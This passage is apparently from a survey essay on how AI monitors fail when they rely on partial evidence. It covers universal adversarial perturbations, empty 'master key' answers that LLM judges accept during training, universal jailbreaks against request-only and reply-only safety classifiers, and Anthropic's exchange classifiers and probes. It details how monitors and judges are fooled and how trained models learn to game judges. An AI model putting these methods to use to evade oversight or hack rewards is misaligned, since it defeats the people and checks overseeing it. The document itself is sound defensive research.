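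Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, left the classifier unchanged and put two parts in front of it: a network that tries to remove the perturbation, and a detector that examines what the network removed to determine whether the classifier gets the cleaned picture or the original. On a test set in which half the pictures carried a perturbation, the defended classifiers kept up to 97.5% of their normal accuracy. An undefended classifier would have kept about 60%, because half the pictures were clean. When the researchers trained the defence on perturbations made for one network and tested it on those made for another, the defended classifiers kept as little as 73.8%.

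This defence also depends on secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker who has the cleaning network can attack it and the classifier together, although they expect their detector to catch the stronger perturbations this produces. Shafahi and colleagues were less hopeful, because attackers who knew about similar cleaning defences against tailored changes had easily defeated them. Borkar and colleagues show a picture of ice cream that was still misclassified after the cleaning network processed it, under several types of universal attack. Their own defence repairs the most vulnerable features inside the classifier. They trained it on one type of attack, and it also worked against others.

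Training the classifier against a perturbation that keeps changing has worked much better than training it on a fixed set of patterns. In Shafahi and colleagues' method, each training step improves the network a little, then updates a single universal perturbation to fool the improved network. This doubles the training time. On ImageNet pictures, AlexNet's accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-101, rose from 7.2% to 74.4% under attack. These figures are more convincing than tests on old perturbations because the researchers computed a new attack for each retrained network.

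On CIFAR-10, training this way protected networks well against universal attacks but much less against changes tailored to each picture. The network that Shafahi and colleagues trained had 93.5% accuracy on clean pictures, 91.8% under universal attack and 17.2% under tailored attack. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021), which uses a separate perturbation for each category during training, reduced the drop in accuracy under universal attack to 0.1 percentage points.

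Mummadi and colleagues measured how large a universal perturbation has to be to cause errors on 75% of pictures. They trained a network on 200 ImageNet categories against changes that each had to work on a group of 32 pictures. This raised the necessary size from 8.4 to 25.6 on the 255-point scale, which is large enough for people to see the pattern clearly. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. They suggest that universal attacks are easier to resist than tailored ones because a tailored change can both blur an object's edges and add misleading structure, while a universal change can only add structure, since the attacker can't erase details of a picture they have never seen.

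Later attacks needed no inside knowledge of the classifier. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, built striped perturbations using only the final labels a classifier returned. With 32 practice pictures, they fooled VGG-16 on more than half of 10,000 new ones. They also tested the attack against four defences on CIFAR-10: smoothing, JPEG compression, another method of cleaning the picture, and training on perturbed pictures. Accuracy fell to around 50% under a moderate perturbation and close to 20% under one twice as large. A monitor that tells users whether it has passed or flagged their input provides the same kind of information. But the attack tests two versions of each practice picture at every step, so 32 pictures and 1,000 steps take up to 64,000 queries, which an operator could notice.

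### Vision-language models

All these networks are now out of date. Many newer systems use an image encoder to turn a picture into a list of numbers, which a language model can then use to describe the picture or answer questions about it. CLIP, a common family of encoders, learns by matching pictures with their captions. Because so many systems use CLIP encoders, one perturbation might work on all of them.

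Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested this by building a single perturbation against 64 CLIP encoders. At each step, their algorithm concentrated on the encoders that the current version fooled least. They allowed changes of up to 12 on the 255-point scale and tested the result on nine other encoders. Averaged over eight image datasets, classification accuracy fell by 75.6% of its original value. The drop was 48.4% when they built the perturbation against only one encoder, and 69.2% with 16. A cheater can therefore make a perturbation more effective against an unknown monitor by building it against many public models.

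The same perturbation had a weaker and more uneven effect on four vision-language models. BLIP2's caption score fell by 64% on one dataset, LLaVA's scores fell by between 25% and 40% across four tests, and MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4% on one of its tests.

A lower score still doesn't mean that the attacker controls the answer. A monitor that gives a confused description of a harmful picture might flag it anyway. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores disruption and successful steering separately. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attempted steering in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They chose a target picture, such as a cat, and computed one change that makes a model describe other pictures as if they showed the target. They used public encoders to compute the change, then tested it on commercial models whose workings they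 could not see. On new pictures, their success rate was higher than the best earlier universal method's by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. Both models are old now, but the attack shows that a universal change can push a model towards a chosen answer, which is closer than disruption to what a cheater needs from a monitor.

Defences for these systems are improving from a low base. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compares defences for CLIP on ImageNet under attack. Accuracy was 1.2% for undefended CLIP, 14% to 21% for three versions retrained to resist attacks, and 58.4% for the paper's new method. The attacks were tailored to each image, so a universal perturbation of the same size should do no more damage, as long as the test found close to the worst tailored changes. Earlier defences against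 universal perturbations have had mixed results on newer targets. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that read several pictures at once, and its universal perturbation still succeeded about 70% of the time against each of two defences published in 2021 and 2022.

The most direct evidence about monitors is more reassuring. *Guard models* are small models that screen what goes into or comes out of a larger one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that alters harmless pictures so that guard models flag them. Between 76% and 86% of the changes worked on the guard model they were tailored to, but only 0.7% to 3.7% worked on a different one. The paper attributes this to the models' different image encoders. These changes were neither universal nor built against many encoders at once, so an attack like that of Huang and colleagues might transfer better. It would also have to change verdicts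 in the opposite direction, from "flag" to "pass". The low transfer rate is a reason to use several monitors with different encoders, but until someone tests such an attack on guard models, we can't rule out a single picture-wide change that passes them all.

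## Empty answers that AI judges mark as correct

A language model that grades text can also approve a bad input even when it receives all the evidence. These inputs can be far simpler than a computed pattern of pixels. For example, some judges accept a single colon as the solution to a maths problem.

### How a model judges answers in training

Developers often train a model to reason by giving it questions and rewarding correct answers, which makes similar answers more likely in future. This form of reinforcement learning needs an automatic way to tell which answers are correct. The simplest is a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that they rejected 14% of correct ones on average. For example, a program may not recognise that "180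 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same.

Many developers therefore use a second language model as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the response agrees with the reference. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Such a judge is a monitor with access to the whole output, and its task looks easy because it doesn't have to work out the correct answer.

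### A training run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that led the researchers to the problem. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, yet the judge kept rewarding them. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases. Most of the others were also opening phrases, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

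Training had found a universal way to pass the judge without any human attacker, as a side effect of rewarding whatever the judge accepted. By contrast, researchers had to write search programs to find master prints and universal perturbations.

### Ten responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues called such responses *master keys* and tested ten of them. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The team submitted each one as the answer to every question in five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. The judges included general-purpose models and models that other developers had trained to grade answers. The false positive rate is the share of questions on which a judge accepted the empty response.

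| Judge | "Thought process:" on mixed-subject questions | Average over all ten responses and five benchmarks | Highest rate for any response on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 54.1% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
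| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 17.3% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems, even though it looks almost immune in the first column. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of olympiad-level problems despite its low average. Testing one phrase on one benchmark can therefore greatly underestimate a judge's worst failure rate.

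A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to whether it will reject empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time on a standard test of judges, yet it accepted the word "Solution" as a correct answer to 90.9% of the olympiad-level problems.

Blocking the ten known responses would not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known ones. They found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o marked as correct on half of a set of grade-school problems.

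### Why a judge passes an empty answer

The researchers had instructed the general-purpose judges to say no if a response was unclear or incomplete. A judge that followed this instruction would have rejected every master key. The verdicts of the judges that accepted one must have depended on something else, which makes this a case of partial reliance.

One explanation is that a capable judge solves the question itself, sees that its own solution matches the reference answer, and says yes without using the response. Zhao and colleagues noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this. It would also help to explain why the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 accepted more empty responses than the 7- and 14-billion versions. (The smallest version accepted the fewest, but it was a poor judge that barely agreed with human graders.)

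To test this explanation, the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference answer to compare. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The judge did better on these math problems because it could no longer rely on the question. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question is also riskier there, because a judge may need it to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

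*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a similar problem in a judge for questions about pictures, which passed 11.5% of responses that contained no final answer. The figure rose to 14.1% when the judge could also see the picture, perhaps because it then worked out the missing answer itself.

But some judges accept empty answers even when they have no question to solve. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B, a judge released in 2026, only the reference answer and the response. It marked a response of just "{" as correct on 84.7% of maths problems.

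Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and a misleading response can steer that reasoning. They found that xVerify, a family of judges trained to give a verdict directly, resisted fake answers much better. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Zhao and colleagues told the general-purpose judges to answer with a single word, and many still failed.

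Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably lower their false positive rates. Zhao and colleagues asked four judges to think step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On the grade-school problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning may have encouraged it to solve the problems instead of grading the answers. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time.

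### Training a judge on unfinished solutions

The most successful remedy was to train the judge on the opening sentences of solutions, labelled as wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical sentence describes "what we need to find" but gives no answer. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and trained new judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training set.

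The 7-billion-parameter version accepted none of the master keys on the three mathematics benchmarks and at most 2.9% on the other two. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted at most 5.4%. The smaller version agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so the judges were not simply rejecting everything.

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training in judging answers. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%. Adding the unfinished solutions mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as an 11.5% false positive rate on open-ended questions when the answer was a blank space.

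Other strings still work occasionally. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried a large collection of newly found strings on the smaller Master-RM. At least one string passed on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the benchmark. A single string would pass on fewer, because this figure counts a problem if any string works, like the any-match rule in phones. When the researchers added the strings to the end of a full but wrong solution, none changed the judge's verdict.

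### Which passkeys training finds

Huang and colleagues saw a collapse like the one Zhao and colleagues reported. They trained a small judge to recognise correct answers that a rule-based program had missed, which raised the share it caught from 49% to 62%. They then trained a model, rewarding a response if either the judge or the program accepted it. After about 450 steps, the reward surged, but the quality of the answers, as graded independently by GPT-4o, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The model had learned to write a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the program would have rejected but the judge accepted. The judge as it was before this extra training was less accurate on the standard test, but using it to train a model did not lead to the same collapse.

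Li and colleagues trained a very small model ten times on MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Five of the runs collapsed, as did three of ten on grade-school problems. Of the wrong outputs the judge accepted in these runs, 88% were completely empty. The researchers then retrained the judge to reject misleading strings and realistic wrong answers, and none of 20 further runs collapsed. A larger model exploited the original judge less, probably because it could earn more rewards with correct answers, but the judge still accepted between 96 and 191 of its wrong outputs per run.

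A judge may have many passkeys that training never finds. Training can reinforce a passkey only if the model happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore estimated the expected number of rewards that a passkey earns in each training step as

*N* × *p* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is how often the model produces the passkey before training, and *f* is how often the judge accepts it.

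In their small model, *p* was naturally tiny, with only 19 of 174,760 responses resembling any of 14 known kinds of passkey. The researchers raised it by adding passkeys to the model's earlier training examples. In one run, the model then wrote "{" in 2.46% of responses and "Thought process:" in 0.66%. The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. With 256 responses per step, "{" earned about 4.3 rewards per step and "Thought process:" about 1.5. The model began to exploit "{" first, at step 40, although the judge accepted it less often. Use of "Thought process:" began to rise quickly ten steps later, and it had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

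In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited the judge, the first passkey to become common was the one with the highest expected reward. That passkey also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. The worst-case pass rate is therefore a poor predictor of which passkey the model learns first, though further training can shift the model towards one that the judge accepts more often.

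The model exploited judges only on hard problems. It rarely solved these honestly, so a passkey was often the only response in its group to earn a reward. The training method gives such a response extra weight. This is awkward for developers, who need hard problems to improve a capable model.

Developers can't detect the problem from the reward alone. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment in which a deliberately weakened judge gave a final score of 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that even with a complete record of training, no one can tell which accepted answers are wrong without separate information about correctness. A person who reads "Thought Process:" thousands of times has that information, since it is obviously not an answer. A passkey that looks like real work would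 be harder to spot, and the developer would have to check some of the accepted answers independently.

### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges differ widely in how often they accept empty answers. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 fake answers, each of a different kind, on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B, which so often accepted "{", accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems, so testing it with only that phrase, the most famous master key, would have made it look fairly safe. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other twelve. The researchers considered these rates too low for their small model to exploit, so they did not train it against this judge.

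*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that the strongest commercial judges, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus, scored between 96% and 98% on 80 hand-written pairs of answers meant to expose common biases in judges. But adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes out its verdict as text, including Opus with reasoning on. These judges are therefore also influenced by features that should not matter, even if they no longer mark a lone colon as correct.

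*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates a fair number of wrong rewards from an imperfect judge. That is plausible for scattered mistakes, which don't consistently reward any one trick. But the paper did not test specifically for exploitation, and in one group of its runs, responses grew until 35% to 96% of them hit the length limit. The paper leaves open whether the models were adding useful detail or had learned that the judge scored long answers higher.

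## Classifiers that read only the request or only the reply

The AI judges that accepted empty answers usually received both the question and the response. Classifiers that guard a model against misuse may receive only one of the two. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced a design in which one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the model's reply. Someone trying to misuse the model can therefore try to make the request and the reply each look harmless on its own.

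### Universal jailbreaks

To *jailbreak* a model is to word a request so that the model's safeguards fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably across a domain and draws out detailed harmful information, which in effect removes the model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that works consistently, unlike a single toxic output.

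Defenders worry more about the recipe because the worst harms take many steps. Someone with no training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help at almost every stage and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose a process has ten necessary steps, and a jailbreak has the same independent chance of working on each. A jailbreak with a 60% chance per step works on all ten about 0.6% of the time, while one with a 95% chance does so about 60% of the time. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, which they call illustrative, to argue that a jailbreak that often fails gives an amateur far less help than a universal one.

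This calculation overstates the defender's chances, because an attacker can use different jailbreaks for different steps. A narrow jailbreak can also be serious by itself. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity includes breadth as one of four factors, but assessors can raise the rating when a narrow technique produces something severe enough, such as a new vulnerability in widely used software.

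In June 2026, the US government put export controls on the model Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the flaw's severity as contested.

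### The suffixes of 2023

An early universal jailbreak closely resembled a universal perturbation. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that appending the same string of characters to many different harmful requests could make a model comply, and that the string worked on several models.

At the time, a model's main protection was often its own training to refuse. Developers have since added separate classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues state that one that reads only the reply mitigates these strings. This makes sense, because the string changes how the model responds to the request but does not necessarily disguise the reply. A classifier that never sees the request never sees the string either, so here a partial view is an advantage. (Another defence, the certified filter, checks many shortened copies of a prompt.)

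The problem persists, though. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, wondered in June 2026 whether Anthropic had ever fully dealt with this class of attacks, and pointed to its classifiers as the relevant work.

### One classifier for each half

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example requests and replies, some allowed and some forbidden. Software then translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and the developers train the classifiers on the results.

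The request classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. The reply classifier runs while the model writes. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore watch an answer appear without waiting for a final check.

Sharma and colleagues offered outside testers up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 active participants together spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They had to find one jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. Even across all of a person's reports, nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, which partly answers the worry about attackers who switch techniques. But the prototype also refused about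 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

A later version was practical. Anthropic reports that it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests on chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic also reports that testers in a bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

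Sharma and colleagues measured what each classifier contributed to the prototype by replaying a sample of the testers' prompts. With only the model's own training to refuse, 14% of the prompts succeeded. This rate was low partly because many testers had reworded the questions until they were no longer very harmful. The request classifier reduced the rate to 2%. Adding the reply classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, which reduced the rate to 0.5%.

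### Harm that neither half shows

When one classifier reads only the request and another reads only the reply, one can catch what the other misses only if the request or the reply contains enough evidence of harm by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing at Anthropic found exchanges in which the request and the reply each looked harmless alone, and the harm was clear only when the reply was read together with the request.

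In ordinary conversation, too, nobody can judge the reply "the second one, but use twice as much" without knowing the question. If the same reply could follow either an innocent request or a dangerous one, a classifier that reads only the reply can't tell the two cases apart, however well its developers train it. The same limit applied to Xu's monitors when a leaked address looked like any other. Reading more of the reply, as some filters need to, would not help because the missing evidence is in the request.

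The first designers foresaw this and trained the request classifier to block prompts that tried to set up coded communication, or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without the request. The request classifier therefore had to detect disguises that the reply classifier would miss, before the model had written anything, but the newer attacks got past both classifiers.

Some failures were not due to the partial view. Cunningham and colleagues note that a reader can recognize many disguised replies without seeing the request. When a reply classifier misses one of these, the failure is partial reliance, because the classifier received the evidence but did not use it.

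These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker, because it reasons less well when it has to work around a disguise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that lowers the score less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the request, so these results don't show how much that kind would lower the score.

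### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates a model's reply together with the request that prompted it. It first evaluates the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it evaluates each new batch of tokens along with the request. The researchers needed no special training method; they used the existing kind of request classifier and gave it the whole exchange as input.

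To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack both. The testers now had eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Sufficiently detailed again meant at least half as detailed as the answers of a model without safeguards. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

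Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions against the old pair of classifiers, which read the request and the reply separately. The testers estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack, which took 100 hours, worked on all eight questions against the new classifier, which reads the request and reply together. The new classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair.

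Anthropic's summary of the work reports an improvement of more than half, and failures per query did fall by slightly more than half, from about 19 per million to about 9. But the counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference. The first system received 75% of the queries, so if the two systems were equally strong, each of the 15 failures had a 75% chance of occurring in the first. The probability that at least 13 of them would occur there is about 25%.

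The universal jailbreaks are even weaker evidence. Four in 695,000 queries is 5.8 per million and one in 226,000 is 4.4 per million, so the rates hardly differ. The gap between 27 and 100 hours is larger, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak.

The calculation also treats queries as independent trials, which they are not. A few skilled people may account for most of the failures, and one of them can send thousands of queries while refining a single idea. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than calculated.

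The two systems also differed in more than what their classifiers could see. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because in the earlier work the strength of the whole system had depended mainly on its classifiers. That is reasonable, but a newer model may also refuse more by itself. The difference in classifier size seems harder to dismiss. The old system used a smaller model to check replies, whereas the exchange classifier used a larger one for everything and so needed more compute. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist jailbreaks better, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model rather than from checking the request and reply together. A fairer test would have used the same larger model for the old reply classifier.

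Pooling the results of later systems makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic later built two more systems around exchange classifiers, and testers found eight high-risk failures in about 993,000 queries to all three. If these systems had been no stronger than the original pair, the probability of a split at least as favourable to them as 13 failures against eight would have been about 4.5%. Something had probably improved, but the later systems also used newer models, and the researchers had changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions. The pooled results therefore can't show that reading both halves of the exchange caused the improvement.

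The case for the exchange classifier therefore rests more on logic than on these counts. A reply-only classifier cannot reliably judge a reply that is ambiguous without its request. The exchange classifier avoids this limit because it also reads the request. The experiment gives little evidence of how often real attackers run into the limit.

Reading both halves may also have a drawback, because the exchange classifier reads text that the attacker wrote. An attacker can influence what a reply-only classifier reads only through the model. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system could use both kinds together, but they tested the exchange classifier without a separate reply classifier.

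### A cheap first reader

Cunningham and colleagues next put a light classifier in front of a more accurate one to save the extra computing. The first uses about a third as much computing as the second and reads every exchange. It sends the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the second, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the developers could make the first classifier very sensitive.

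The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which cut compute by a factor of three before any screening. Testers found five high-risk failures in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as with the single exchange classifier.

However, as in Google's system for Gemini, screening again relies on a partial view, so any trick that reliably fools the first stage works on the whole system. The developers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own collection, but that rate is an average over known attacks.

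No attack in the bounty programme got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme is a search for the worst case, so its result depends on the searchers and their tools. One group of testers made hundreds of thousands of queries without finding passkeys that another group found.

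### Reading the model's activations

The final system replaces the light classifier with a probe, a small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input. Google also uses probes to screen requests to Gemini. The guarded model already computes these activations as it writes, and they depend on both the request and the reply so far, so the probe can use information from both without processing the text itself.

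At each token, the probe computes a score

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations at that point, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work through with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. That makes the probe roughly 20,000 times cheaper.

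The probe was harder to train than the formula suggests, because each training example has one label for a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange before it is complete. If two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

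They also averaged the scores over 16-token windows during training, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. Each window is only about a sentence long, so a short harmful passage can still raise the average. Much longer windows worsened the probe's performance.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, which was better than the light classifier and almost as good as the stronger one. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier worked better than using either alone, since they tended to make different mistakes. The outputs of two ordinary classifiers matched more often, so pairing them helped less.

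In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four systems, with compute use given relative to the system with separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | Computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
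|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest improvement is in computing. It needs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, and adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the final rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the version published in 2025. But the researchers' own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

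Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system. They found one high-risk failure, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the test used the fewest queries of the four. At the rate testers found universal jailbreaks in the separate classifiers, a test of this size would find only about one on average, and none about a third of the time.

### Attacks and tests since then

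In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's request classifier for GPT-5. Experts took months to develop it, and each run sent more than 600,000 queries from accounts the companies had exempted from bans. Both companies have since added defences against it. UK AISI says the Anthropic system had withstood 3,700 hours of human testing with one complete failure, which matches the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, so it's unclear whether the same attack would work against the probe-based system.

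UK AISI mainly recommends monitoring that compares exchanges, because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss that the same user has just triggered thousands of alarms. On an ordinary account, that many alarms would probably lead to a ban long before the attack was finished.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that defences differ considerably between companies. It tested four models in July 2026, using 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known techniques. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous domains, which is easier to achieve than getting answers to every question in a set. The tests found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

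When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal for Grok and 231 of 500 (46%) for Gemini, up from 6% and 2% in random trials. The random trials had therefore greatly understated what a knowledgeable attacker could do. The experts still found no universal combinations for Claude or GPT.

Even so, if the 1,000 failed combinations were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still succeed. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks might remain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, such as UK AISI's. Davies reported in December 2025 that UK AISI had jailbroken every leading system it had tested, although for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

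Anthropic has since added a monitor that reads the whole conversation. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The model has already processed the text, so the assessment takes only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

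Self-assessment checks the request and reply together, but the model doing the checking is the one the user has been trying to manipulate. Wording that got the model to answer might also get it to judge the conversation harmless. The 78% is an average that depends on what the stronger classifier can recognise, so it doesn't measure how well self-assessment would withstand a jailbreak designed to fool both.

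## Filters that look for keywords or read a limited stretch of text

Anthropic's classifiers read whole requests, whole replies or both. Many filters that need less compute use much less information. Some classify a text only by the words it contains, which is a form of partial reliance. Others have a partial view because they read only the first few hundred or few thousand tokens.

### When harmless words outvote harmful ones

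The simplest text filter blocks anything that contains a word on a list. It misses harmful text that uses other words, and it blocks news reports, court documents and security advice that mention "malware" or "firearm". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on Astroware AI's family of guard models, treats relying on keywords as a major cause of wrongly refused requests. For each narrow category of harm, the developers generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with the same alarming words where possible, so that a model trained on both harmful and harmless prompts could not rely on the words alone.

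Other filters give every word a score and add up the scores. Suppose a filter flags any message that scores 5 or more. A message with three suspicious words worth 3 points each scores 9, so the filter flags it. If the same message also contains 50 ordinary words worth −0.1 each, the total falls to 4 and the message passes, even though the filter has read every word. Adding up scores is a sensible way to guess what kind of message is typical, but it lets harmless content offset harmful content, which is just as dangerous in a long message as in a short one.

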